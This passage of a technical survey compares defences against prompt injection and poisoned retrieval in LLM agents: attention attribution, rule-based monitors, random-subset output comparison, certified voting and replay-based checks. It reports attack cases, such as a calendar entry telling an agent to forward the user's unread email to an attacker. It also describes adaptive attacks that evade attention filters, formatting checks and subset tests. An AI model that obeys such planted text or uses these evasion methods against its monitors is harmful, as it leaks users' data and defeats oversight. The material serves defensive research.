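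The search with Shapley values provably finds every responsible segment if all of them are necessary or if any one is enough. In both cases, a group's Shapley value is positive if the group contains a responsible segment and zero otherwise. If there are at most $K$ responsible segments, at most $K$ groups have positive values, so the search never discards one of these groups. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, but the experiments estimated them from 20 random orders.

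If an attacker plants more than $K$ segments, TracLLM can remove the ones it has identified, rerun the model, and search again if the output has not changed. With ten copies of a malicious instruction in each context, it stopped after an average of 2.1 rounds, and the attack success rate fell from 79% to 1%. However, a single search took about 11 minutes on the longest documents.

### Attention over random subsets

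*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) aims to replace methods like ContextCite, which have to fit a new linear model for every response. Attention weights offer a signal that takes less computation. These are numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to its representation of the current one. AttnTrace, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, also uses these weights.

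1. Draw 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the segments.
2. Give the model the user's task, one subset and the original output, and read the attention from the output's tokens to every token in the subset.
3. Score each segment by the average attention to its five strongest tokens.
4. Average each segment's scores over the 30 subsets, counting 0 when the segment is absent.

The method uses only five tokens because attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few, often punctuation marks, and the rest add noise. Subsets help because attention weights add up to 1, so passages that support the same output have to share attention. If the model processes $m$ tokens identically, each can receive at most $1/m$ of the attention. With five planted passages among 50, each shares attention with four other planted passages in the full context but with only 1.6 on average in a subset of 20, so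 its score stands out more clearly from those of harmless passages.

AttnTrace and the subset test both draw random subsets, but AttnTrace never generates new outputs. In this example, only 7% of its subsets are clean, so comparing outputs would show little contrast, but attention can still identify the planted passages. AttnTrace's accuracy is therefore indirect evidence about the subset test.

On HotpotQA, with five planted passages among 50 and a small Llama model, AttnTrace achieved a precision and recall of 0.95, while TracLLM scored 0.80 on both. Precision is the share of the passages a method identified that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that it identified. AttnTrace took about 8 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took 135. AttnTrace does not need access to the model that produced the output. When it used the small Llama model to analyse answers from GPT-5,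 removing the five highest-ranked passages cut the success rate of a prompt injection from 60% to 0%.

Wang and colleagues also built an attack that used full access to the model to optimize planted text, so that the text would produce a false answer while receiving little attention. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 94% and 98% of 50 questions, but AttnTrace identified the planted text every time. When the optimization aimed only for low attention, the success rates fell to 28% and 62%. This suggests that it is hard to control an output with text that receives little attention.

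The test was narrow, though. Each context had one planted text and ten clean documents, so attention was never split among several planted texts. The attack also minimized average attention over the whole planted text, whereas AttnTrace scores only the five tokens that receive the most attention. An attacker who targeted that score directly might do better.

AttnTrace starts from an output already known to be bad and returns a fixed number of segments, so on a clean context it would return the most influential segments even though none were manipulated. Its high precision therefore doesn't measure false alarms.

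A second program can examine the segments that AttnTrace ranks highest. On long contexts, the detector DataSentinel flagged every clean example. When it read only AttnTrace's top three segments, it flagged 6% of clean examples and missed between 0% and 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

### Judging the influential text

AgentWatcher, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, builds this second step into a detector for agents. The detector works without prior evidence that an action is bad. When the agent proposes an action, an attribution model reads the full context once and finds the three short stretches of text that receive the most attention from that action. The program keeps some text around each, about 630 tokens in total, to reduce the chance of cutting an instruction in half.

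A second model, the monitor, then receives this text, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Some rules describe prompt injection, such as text that diverts the agent from the user's task or asks for secrets. Others describe exceptions, such as instructions the agent must follow to complete the task, or content from a source the user named. The monitor outputs a short reason and a yes-or-no decision, and quotes any malicious instruction it finds.

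On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the success rates of two attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73% to 71%. On six sets of long documents and code, no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. AgentWatcher also stopped every attack on AgentDyn, a newer agent benchmark with a larger number of harmless instructions that agents need to follow, and the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues found that no other defence in their comparison combined a low attack success rate with relatively good task completion.

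Most of this protection comes from the monitor and its rules. When the monitor read the whole context without attribution, attack success on AgentDojo stayed the same. Attribution helped more on some long contexts, cutting the success rate of one attack on code completion from 10% to 3%. Each check took about 8 seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only for risky actions.

They also tested attacks aimed at the monitor. It reduced the success rates of two automated attackers from 60% and 55% without a defence to 8% and 6%. Ahad and colleagues' audit is less favourable, because AgentWatcher flagged both authorized and unauthorized actions when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

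A monitor that applies rules to the suspect segment can compare the text with the user's task, which it can't do with a disagreement score alone. It can allow an email with the account number the user asked for and flag one that tells the agent to pay someone else. It can also show the user the offending sentence, which is more useful than a warning that $D$ was 0.57.

The subset test could in return help a monitor by identifying false alarms. In one false alarm on AgentDyn, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and AgentWatcher flagged a harmless email asking for a replacement light bulb. If removing that email had left the purchase unchanged, its estimated effect would have been close to zero, and the program could have ignored the alarm.

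Neither step reliably catches a plain false statement, because AgentWatcher's rules mainly concern instructions. The monitor may even approve a wrong account number that appears to come from the supplier the user named, because of the exception for named sources.

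## Attackers who aim for agreement across subsets

Most of the planted text in the experiments so far came from attackers who did not know that a program would compare outputs across subsets. An adaptive attacker would try to make the outputs agree, so that a payment to the false account raises no alarm.

Attackers have difficulty making outputs agree while some subsets are clean. *ReliabilityRAG* checks for contradictions on the reasoning that an attack is worth making only if it changes the answer, and the changed answer will contradict the one that honest documents support. As earlier sections showed, an attacker can evade this check by choosing an output that some clean subsets produce anyway, or by changing something the program doesn't compare. The attacker can also saturate the context, which means corrupting enough of it that almost no subset is clean. We can calculate how much they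 would need to corrupt by counting the subsets that would remain clean.

### The contest

Suppose the attacker can write text $x$ into at most $r$ of the $n$ segments, and that this text changes the full-context output. Let $q(x)$ be the share of all possible subsets of $m$ segments on which the model also gives the attacker's output. The program draws $T$ subsets, compares each output with the full-context output, and raises an alarm if more than $c$ of them differ. The attacker then goes undetected with probability

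$$E(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{c} \binom{T}{j} (1-q)^j q^{\,T-j},$$

which is simply $q^T$ when the program tolerates no differences.

$E$ rises with $q$, so the attacker's best plan is to maximize the average effect of the text over random subsets. The defender chooses $m$, $T$ and $c$ in advance and wants to make the attacker's best result as poor as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,T,\,c}\ \max_{x}\ E(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(m,T,c) \le \alpha,$$

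where $F$ is the false alarm rate and $\alpha$ is the highest rate the user will accept. The cost of model runs also limits $T$.

If no clean subset can produce the attacker's output, then $q$ is at most $1-p$, where $p$ is again the chance of drawing a clean subset. Planted text reaches this limit if it produces the attacker's output in every other subset, and no wording can exceed it.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo et al., 2026) defines a related game for RAG systems. A defender receives two sets of passages for the same question in random order, one clean and one containing a limited number of planted passages. An attack is stealthy if no efficient defender can identify the corrupted set much more often than by guessing. The paper's own defender, which looks at how unevenly the model's attention falls on the passages, chose correctly 78% of the time on average against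 existing attacks. An alarm has a harder task because a real program receives only one context and has no clean version to compare it with.

### What secret draws protect

An attacker who knew in advance which ten subsets of five segments the program would draw from 100 could taint them all by planting text in one segment of each, which takes at most ten segments. When the draws are secret, ten planted segments leave 58% of subsets clean, and the program raises an alarm with probability 0.9998 in the ideal case. For subsets of 50, an attacker who knew the draws could nearly always taint all ten with two well-chosen segments.

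An attacker who doesn't know which subsets the program will draw can still build a copy of the system, draw other random subsets and measure $q$ on those. The formula for $E$ depends on $q$ and $T$ but not on which subsets are drawn, so text that does well on the attacker's draws will do equally well on the defender's. Keeping the subset size secret adds little protection, because planted segments that taint nearly all small subsets taint an even larger share of big ones.

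Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the test catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

An attacker who can react to the draws can do much more damage. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study a game in which an adversary sends items to a sampling program one at a time and sees whether the program kept each one before sending the next. In their simplest example, the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the program keeps each with a fixed probability. The adversary always sends a number larger than every number kept so far and smaller than every number discarded. The final sample is exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is far from the true one, even though every draw was fair.

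This strategy needs numbers of enormous precision. When the items come from a more limited range, a large enough sample stays representative whatever the adversary does. For a program that maintains a uniform random sample of $k$ items, it is enough that

$$k \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the family of properties whose frequencies the sample must reproduce to within $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For data fixed in advance, a similar bound holds with $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ replaced by the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity. For example, a family of a million cut-off points on a line has a VC dimension of 1, but the logarithm of a million is about 14. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that some increase in sample size is unavoidable for certain families, where much smaller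 samples fail.

An agent's context is too short for this theorem to help. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires a sample of 738 items for a single property and 3,501 for a million properties. A program should instead prevent the attacker from adapting to its subsets, by drawing them after the context is complete and drawing new ones at every step. If it reused the same subsets across steps to save computation, the agent's visible actions could reveal which segments the runs had included, and the attacker could write the next web page or email accordingly.

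Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, trace failures of this kind to one cause: the program's randomness is no longer independent of its input. One classic method estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers by multiplying each number by a random sign, adding the results and squaring the total. For a list of 100 numbers that are each 1 or −1, the right answer is 100. If the signs in the list match the random signs, the estimate is 10,000.

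Woodruff and Zhou stress that this dependence can arise without an attacker. In an agent, it could arise whenever an alarm changes the next action, because that action determines which text the agent reads next. Fresh draws restore independence with or without an attacker.

### The price of saturation

When the subsets are secret and drawn afresh each time, the attacker has to plant enough segments that every subset is likely to contain at least one. Against ten subsets of 50, planting 10 of the 100 segments is enough, since the chance that a clean subset raises an alarm is only 0.6%. Subsets of five make this much harder, because even with 60 planted segments, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the ten subsets is clean.

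The table shows how many of 100 segments an attacker must control to keep the alarm probability at or below 10%. It assumes ten draws, a full-context run and fully reliable planted text.

| Segments per subset | Alarm if any run differs | Alarm if at least four runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 | 59 | 28 |
| 1 | 99 | 82 |

A program might tolerate three differing runs to reduce false alarms, but for most subset sizes this cuts the number of segments an attacker needs by more than half. Adding runs raises that number only slowly. If any difference triggers an alarm, going from ten runs to 100 raises it from 59 to 74 segments for subsets of five, and from seven to ten for subsets of 50.

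The same numbers apply to genuine facts, because a subset is as likely to miss every segment that states a fact as to miss an equal number of planted ones. With subsets of five, false alarms therefore stay at or below 10% only if the fact appears in at least 59 of the 100 segments. With subsets of 50, seven segments are enough. Shrinking the subsets raises the number of segments an attacker must plant and the number that must state a genuine fact by the same amount.

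Few real contexts contain a fact 59 times, so a defender has to use larger subsets, which are easy for an attacker to saturate, or leave "cannot tell" replies out of the comparison. Leaving out those replies removes these false alarms, but the program will then miss a planted account number that no honest segment contradicts.

Mixing subset sizes does not resolve this conflict. Five subsets of 50 and five of 5 did well in the earlier calculation because the program compared subsets only with one another. With a full-context run, an attacker needs slightly fewer segments to saturate the mixture than to saturate ten subsets of five, 53 instead of 59. The mixture may still make the attacker's text harder to write, because it has to work beside four other segments as well as beside 49, and more surrounding material might dilute it. No experiment has measured how much this helps.

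In a RAG system, the number of passages an attacker must plant depends on how many passages reach the model, not on the size of the collection. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that searches 2.7 million passages and gives the model the best five. An attacker who plants five passages can fill all five places, which leaves no clean subset of any size. Retrieving more passages helps a subset test much more than it helps an ordinary system. With five planted passages among 50, ten random subsets of five include a clean one 99.98% of the time. For an ordinary system, Mohanty and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 41% of such attacks still succeeded when the model read 50 passages.

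### Duplicates and segment boundaries

Saturation requires many segments that make the same claim, but filtering out exact duplicates does not prevent it. Mohanty and colleagues used planted passages from an earlier attack study, in which a language model wrote each one separately. No two were identical, so a filter for exact duplicates removed none.

A looser check for shared vocabulary could remove clean passages before planted ones, because on MS MARCO, a collection of web snippets, the planted passages were slightly less similar to one another than the clean passages were. It would also remove the legitimate repetition that the subset test depends on.

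Counting sources is more promising than counting texts. If the program puts everything from one sender into a single segment, an attacker who sends 60 emails from one address controls only one segment. An attacker with 60 addresses still controls 60 segments, but addresses that the recipient has reason to trust are harder to obtain than text is to write. Mohanty and colleagues suggest limiting how many retrieved documents may come from one source, but have not tested this.

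Attackers can also influence where segment boundaries fall. Suppose a context holds 20 emails, one of them planted. If the program keeps emails whole and draws subsets of five, three-quarters of the subsets omit the planted email, and at least one of ten draws will almost certainly omit it. If the program instead splits text by length, the planted email might fill 20 segments while each honest email fills one. Only 2% of subsets drawn from these 39 segments contain no planted text, and the probability of an alarm over ten draws is 18% if every piece of the long email can change the output.

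Splitting documents into short pieces may also damage planted text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that splitting made earlier attacks much less effective, because the cuts often went through the planted text. Their own attack, trained to withstand such processing, succeeded on 88% of questions against a system whose settings the attacker did not know, compared with 54% for the next best attack. Their attack still succeeded on 73% of questions when the system reworded both the questions and the retrieved passages.

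Although Hu and colleagues did not test a comparison or a vote over subsets, their results suggest that splitting by length gives the attacker more segments without reliably breaking the text inside them. Splitting by author avoids this problem.

### A certificate that assumes fragile attacks

The counting bound holds however robust the planted text is, but some related defences assume that attacks are fragile. SmoothLLM, introduced in 2023, protects a model against prompts designed to make it produce harmful content. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the attacker's added text have changed.

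Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that attack success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one of their fitted curves, the success rate is still about 10% after ten character changes and levels off near 4%.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Let the prompt have $L$ characters, of which $L_a$ belong to the attack, and let the program replace $M$ characters at random. The chance $\beta$ that a single copy defeats the attack is then at least

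$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,L_a)} \frac{\binom{L_a}{i}\binom{L-L_a}{M-i}}{\binom{L}{M}}.$$

The sum is the probability that at least $k$ of the changes land in the attacker's text. With $N$ copies, the defence works if at least half of them defeat the attack, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\beta^t(1-\beta)^{N-t}.$$

In the paper's worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them from the attacker, and the program changes 24 of the 240. The paper's measurements of one attack on Llama 2 imply that changing six characters brings the attack's success rate below 5%, so $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A single copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least about 0.93, and using ten copies raises this guarantee above 0.999.

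The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from existing attacks, but an adaptive attacker would look for text that still works after the changes. If such text survived 60% of the time, the bound would fall to 0.39 for one copy and to about a third for ten copies. Adding copies would then lower the guarantee further, as it does in a vote over mostly tainted subsets. Kumarappan and Mehrotra limit their claim to attackers who cannot see the random seeds or adapt to the altered copies, and they note that a more robust attack would require a larger $k$.

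When some subsets are clean, the subset test can detect attacks that aren't fragile, because it removes planted segments whole. Near saturation, when almost every subset contains planted text, the test depends on the attack sometimes failing, because most of the disagreement comes from those failures. An adaptive attacker would try to make them rare.

### Three models reading one poisoned context

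A small adaptation by the attacker can defeat a defence that looks nearly perfect. TriShieldRAG, built by Mohanty and colleagues, applies three checks. The first screens each document separately for suspicious features, such as repetitive wording. The second ranks the retrieved documents by trust, using their source, the vocabulary they share with the other retrieved documents, and their relevance to the question. In the third, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model) answer from the same remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two give. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

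The main test used 100 questions with five planted passages each. The attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single formatting feature used in the first check. This feature gave every planted document a score exactly at the blocking threshold. An adaptive attacker who changed only the formatting got all 500 documents past the first check. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the corresponding rates were 85% and 86%.

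The adaptation lowered the success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. But it required no optimization and no access to the system, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 62%. The test also favoured the defence because the planted documents carried a label marking their source as untrusted, which no real attacker would supply.

Mohanty and colleagues attribute the defended system's worse result to the retry, which can discard clean documents. Their counts fit this explanation poorly, because the retry discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions when none of the five documents was planted, but never when three or more were. The panel may be a likelier cause. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence conflicted, and the two smaller models outvoted it.

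Another experiment fixed the number of planted documents among the five that the models read. The last column of the table shows the calculated number of runs that would be free of planted text if the system ran a model on each document separately.

| Planted documents out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the three models | Clean runs if read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 5 |
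| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 4 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 2 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 1 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when all the documents were planted and nearly every answer was wrong. Even in mixed contexts, agreement was at most 0.10 lower than in clean ones, so an alarm based on this panel would have had only a small drop to detect.

Although the three models were different, they all saw every planted document, so one document could mislead all of them. A planted document cannot affect a run that does not include it. With four planted documents out of five, reading each document in a separate run would still leave one run without planted text, and its answer could expose the attack if that run's document contained enough to answer the question. Mohanty and colleagues draw the same conclusion: "Isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence." Their panel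 did not use random subsets, so its failure is evidence against comparing models on a shared context, not against the subset test.

The second check also failed sooner than Mohanty and colleagues had predicted. They expected it to rank clean documents above planted ones as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. On Natural Questions, the order reversed when the planted share reached 0.21, and the value was nearly the same in two separate halves of the questions. The order reversed at 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS MARCO. They had based their prediction on the number of planted documents, but the check measures shared words, and planted passages that all support one claim can dominate the shared vocabulary while they are still a minority. They then proposed a formula based on how similar the passages in each group are, but rejected it because it predicted a value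 below 0.21 for MS MARCO, where the measured value was 0.56.

Counting gives the exact chance that a subset is clean, but a defender can't use it to predict how planted text will affect a similarity score, and has to measure that effect for each collection.

### Attacks within a budget and beyond it

No voting certificate allows for all five retrieved documents being planted, so an attack that succeeds in that case does not refute one. If an attacker plants no more documents than a certificate allows for, the attack can succeed only on questions the certificate does not cover. RobustRAG's certificate left most RealtimeQA questions uncovered.

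*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested RobustRAG against five attacks. In each attack, the attacker planted one document and did not know which defence was in use, and the system retrieved five documents. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the paper's new attack, also called DenialRAG, succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 17% of the time against RobustRAG. The highest success rate of any of the five attacks against RobustRAG was 44%, with a small Llama model on HotpotQA.

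Attack success rates against RobustRAG depended very little on which attack was used. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, the five attacks succeeded 57% to 94% of the time without a defence, but only 34% to 39% of the time against RobustRAG. This suggests that the remaining failures had more to do with the questions than with the planted text. Since HotpotQA questions require combining facts, a model that reads one document at a time gives few correct answers to outvote the false one. The scoring may also raise the rate, because it counted any response that contained the false answer as a success, even one that rejected it.

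*SilentRetrieval* (2026) also tested isolated reading and voting, with weaker results. Voting over separate answers from five passages cut the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%, and voting over ten cut it to 31.4%. The system treated two answers as equivalent if their embeddings were similar enough, so it may sometimes have counted a false answer and a true one as the same.

Attackers have also adapted to filters that look for passages that receive unusual amounts of attention. Choudhary and colleagues optimized planted text to give the false answer while spreading attention more evenly over the passages, and succeeded up to 35% of the time. The optimization needed full access to the model and the other passages and took up to 10,000 seconds per question, so they tried only 20 questions from each collection. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports high success against the same filter by spreading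 planted text over several passages. If those passages work only in combination, comparison with the full-context output would expose them, as it did the three-part attack. If each works alone, the attacker still has to plant enough of them to saturate the subsets.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on adaptive attackers. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and harmful requests, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that rely on careful prompt wording, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% with an automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

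Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. By that standard, the extra computation needed to attack the subset test does not make it more secure. With ten draws and a full-context run, each trial of a candidate text takes 11 model runs instead of one, and the random draws make the result noisier, but an attacker can run more trials. The protection from the counting bound does not depend on the attacker's computing power, because no amount of computation can put planted text into a run that excludes it.

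No published experiment appears to have tested an attack optimized to avoid disagreement between subsets. *ReliabilityRAG* comes closest, with a test of an attack adapted to its sampling defence. That attack was more likely to pass the filter but did less harm. In a direct test, the attacker would maximize $q$ on a copy of the system, and the experimenter would report the detection rate for each number of planted segments at a fixed false alarm rate. Under the theory, such an attacker would gain little while most subsets are clean and their outputs agree. The gains should be largest near saturation, and on tasks where some clean subsets already give the output the attacker wants.

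## Using the test inside a running agent

Inside an agent, the test compares actions, and each action changes what the agent reads next. This affects how a program can run the test, how much compute it needs, and what should happen after an alarm.

### Runs without side effects

Each test run has to stop once the model proposes its next tool call, because if eight runs each paid the invoice, the supplier would receive eight payments. The program can reuse the tool results it has already recorded, so the extra runs don't open any emails or query any databases.

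Some attacks become visible only several steps later. To catch them, the program would have to continue the task on each subset in a separate copy of the agent's environment, and such copies are hard to make. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents restore files with Git but leave running programs as they were, so the two no longer match. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves files and running programs together, which adds 1% to 3% to task time. For remote services, it records how to undo each change and refuses requests it cannot undo, but the prototype does this only for database commands. If a service only lets changes be undone, parallel copies also cannot share it, because their changes would interfere with each other. Longer test runs are therefore practical mainly for work on local files.

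Shared services would also make the margins of error given earlier for the agreement rate unreliable, because those margins assume that runs are independent. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that runs are no longer independent if one changes a database that another reads.

### Small differences build up

Agents often take different sequences of actions on the same task. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, and the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question. If two runs on a clean context agree at each step with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, they will match over ten steps only 60% of the time. Comparing whole sequences would then give an expected $D$ of 0.40 without any attack. Runs also tend to diverge early. In Yagubyan's experiments, 60% of first divergences came within the first two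 steps.

AttriGuard avoids this build-up by comparing one step at a time. The second run always starts from the agent's real past actions and proposes only the next one, so earlier differences cannot accumulate. He and colleagues also tell the agent to make independent tool calls together, because a run that spread them over several steps would appear to disagree. A subset test could use both techniques.

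Keeping past actions fixed can leave planted text in a random subset even when its source is dropped. Suppose the agent reads a false account number in an email and then looks the number up. Dropping only the email leaves the false number in the history, as part of the lookup. The program would also have to drop the lookup, its result and any notes the agent based on the email. CausalArmor blanks out the agent's later reasoning for the same reason. But in a long task, most of the history may depend on one early email, and a run without that history may have too little information to continue.

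### Planted text in memory

Many agents save information from one session to use in later ones. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction in a tool result during the first of a series of tasks, then let the agent continue with one of five memory systems. Depending on the system, memory held some form of the instruction after 61% to 99% of first tasks and returned it in 33% to 90% of later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. An automated search for more effective wording raised that range to between 9% and 46%. The attack success rate was only 0% to 5% when the tasks came from several domains and memory already held about 50 unrelated conversations.

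Planted text can also multiply without further work by the attacker. If the agent acts on a stored instruction, the memory system may save a record of that action as a new entry. When memory returned planted text in the main experiment, the results included such later copies 18% to 40% of the time, and 37% to 63% of the time with the more effective wording. These copies can increase $r$ in the subset test. With one planted entry among 20 segments, eight subsets of ten include at least one clean subset 99.6% of the time. With the original and two copies, this falls to 59%. Sharma's certificate for memory also weakens, because it depends on the number of planted entries.

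Letta, one of the five systems, has a core memory that stays in the context across sessions. If the program treats core memory like the developer's instructions and keeps it in every run, a single line planted there will appear in every subset.

The program could limit both problems by recording the source of each memory entry and dropping everything derived from the same source together. It has to keep that record after the source is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store a false memory about the user, which could influence their later behaviour even after the original text was gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

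### AgentSentry: replay after each tool result

The defence in *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves several of these problems without random subsets. It saves the agent's state each time a tool returns a result. Before the agent acts, the defence compares up to four runs from that state, none of which carries out a tool call.

Two of the runs replace the user's request with a fixed probe. The probe is a prompt for the model to report whether the outside text contains instructions to the agent and, if so, to quote them and give the action they call for. The program then deletes the quoted words from the outside text and keeps the rest.

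| Request | Outside text | What the run isolates |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | As received | The action the agent is about to take |
| Probe | As received | The action the outside text calls for |
| Probe | Quoted instructions deleted | Whether the quoted words account for that action |
| User's own | Quoted instructions deleted | Whether the agent's pending action survives without them |

The main rule raises an alarm if the pending action disappears from the last run and the action found by the probe disappears from the third run. Actions match only if they use the same tools with the same arguments, ignoring formatting. Another rule checks for a shift from the user's request towards outside text over the last three tool results. A third rule raises an alarm when the agent proposes a harmful action that the probe exposed earlier.

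In one test, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and an instruction planted in a calendar entry told it to forward the user's unread email to the attacker. The probe exposed the instruction at once. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the event. It still proposed both steps when the program deleted the instruction, so there was no alarm. The agent next proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this when the program deleted the instruction, which set off the alarm. The agent then continued from the cleaned text and finished scheduling the lunch.

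Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max and two models that are several generations old, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. Without a defence, 26–39% of attacks succeeded on average. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, so the true rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 0.4%. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely also rose, from 40–58% to 72–82%. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2–5% of 97 clean tasks.

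The program did worse on harder tests. In 96 longer tasks, the planted text took effect after a delay, worked through memory, or was split into several pieces. Eleven of these attacks succeeded, and the program wrongly flagged nine of 96 matching clean tasks. Of 19 adaptive attacks that worked without a defence, two also succeeded against the program. Both stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact, a kind of text the program is not designed to remove.

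A random subset test would drop that false recipient in some runs because it can remove planted text without recognising it, whereas AgentSentry depends on the model to find and quote the instructions. But AgentSentry keeps nearly all of the legitimate evidence, so looking up an account number seldom causes an alarm. It also needs no clean subset, and can in principle delete every copy of an instruction from a saturated context. AgentSentry's results are only indirect evidence about the subset test, and they mainly support replaying one step at a time from a saved state.

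### The cost in model runs

The subset test adds $T$ model runs to every step it checks. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, an undefended agent made an average of 4.5 model calls on a clean task. Testing ten subsets at every step would raise that average to about 49. AgentSentry raised it only to 8.0, partly because it reuses the agent's own proposal as one of its four runs. With AgentSentry, the average time per clean task rose from 17 to 38 seconds, and the number of tokens rose from about 4,700 to 11,700.

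He et al. timed several other defences on attacked AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A task took 11 seconds without a defence, 17 with MELON, 32 with AttriGuard and 165 with CaMeL, which strictly isolates outside text from the agent's planning.

A subset test can reduce its costs in three ways.

- **Shorter subsets** contain less text. Ten subsets of half the segments contain five times as much outside text as the full context, while ten subsets of a twentieth contain half as much. Every run still has to read the user's request and the tool descriptions, and shorter subsets are more likely to lack necessary facts.
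- **Parallel runs** save time but not money. If all the runs start together, the agent waits only for the slowest. Mehta estimated the price of three complete runs on a short research question at 3 to 15 cents.
- **Testing only before consequential actions** reduces the number of checks. A task with one payment would need ten extra runs instead of about 45.

The last option can miss harm that starts earlier. In 48 of the longer AgentSentry tasks, the attacker did not change the final recipient but made the agent collect more data than the user asked for. Switching off the rule for detecting gradual shifts raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 43. A test that compared only the recipient of the final message would probably miss these attacks too.

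Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, suggests concentrating checks on the first tool result. Of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, 12 used text planted there. No attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at any position. But much of the pattern arose because the agent often finished its task before reaching text planted later. Checking only the first result would miss an attack planted in something the agent is sure to read late in a task.

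### Most alarms will be false

Suppose one context in 1,000 contains planted text, and a test catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 contexts, 100 are attacked and 95 of those set off the alarm. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 clean contexts. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Only about one alarm in 54 is real. Even if a test caught every attack and had a false alarm rate of 2.1%, AgentSentry's lowest, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. Repeated checks also make interruptions more common. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of clean tasks will have at least one.

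A second check could examine only the contexts that set off the alarm. If it confirms 90% of the real attacks that reach it, as assumed in the table, the overall detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5%.

| Share of false alarms that the second check wrongly confirms | Alarms left per 100,000 contexts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| No second check | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1,085 | 8% |
| 5% | 335 | 26% |
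| 1.7% | 170 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 95 | 90% |

For half of the remaining alarms to be real, the second check must reject more than 98% of the false ones. This check can be fairly slow. An inspection by written rules, like AgentWatcher's, takes about 8 seconds, but running it on 5% of contexts adds only 0.4 seconds per context on average.

The developer has to evaluate the second check on clean contexts that have already triggered the subset test, since these may be unusually hard to judge. Repeating the subset test would help little, because a context in which one email holds the answer will keep producing disagreement. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) suggests a demanding trial for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The trial uses harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as one that has the layout and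 signature of an attack but only says that a meeting has moved. A probe that reacts to the layout would confirm many false alarms.

### Responding to an alarm

Stopping the agent at an alarm prevents the harmful action but also abandons the user's task. With AgentSentry defending Qwen3-Max on 560 attacked office tasks, no attack succeeded, whether the agent stopped or continued with cleaned text. The agent completed 92% of the tasks when it continued and 55% when it stopped.

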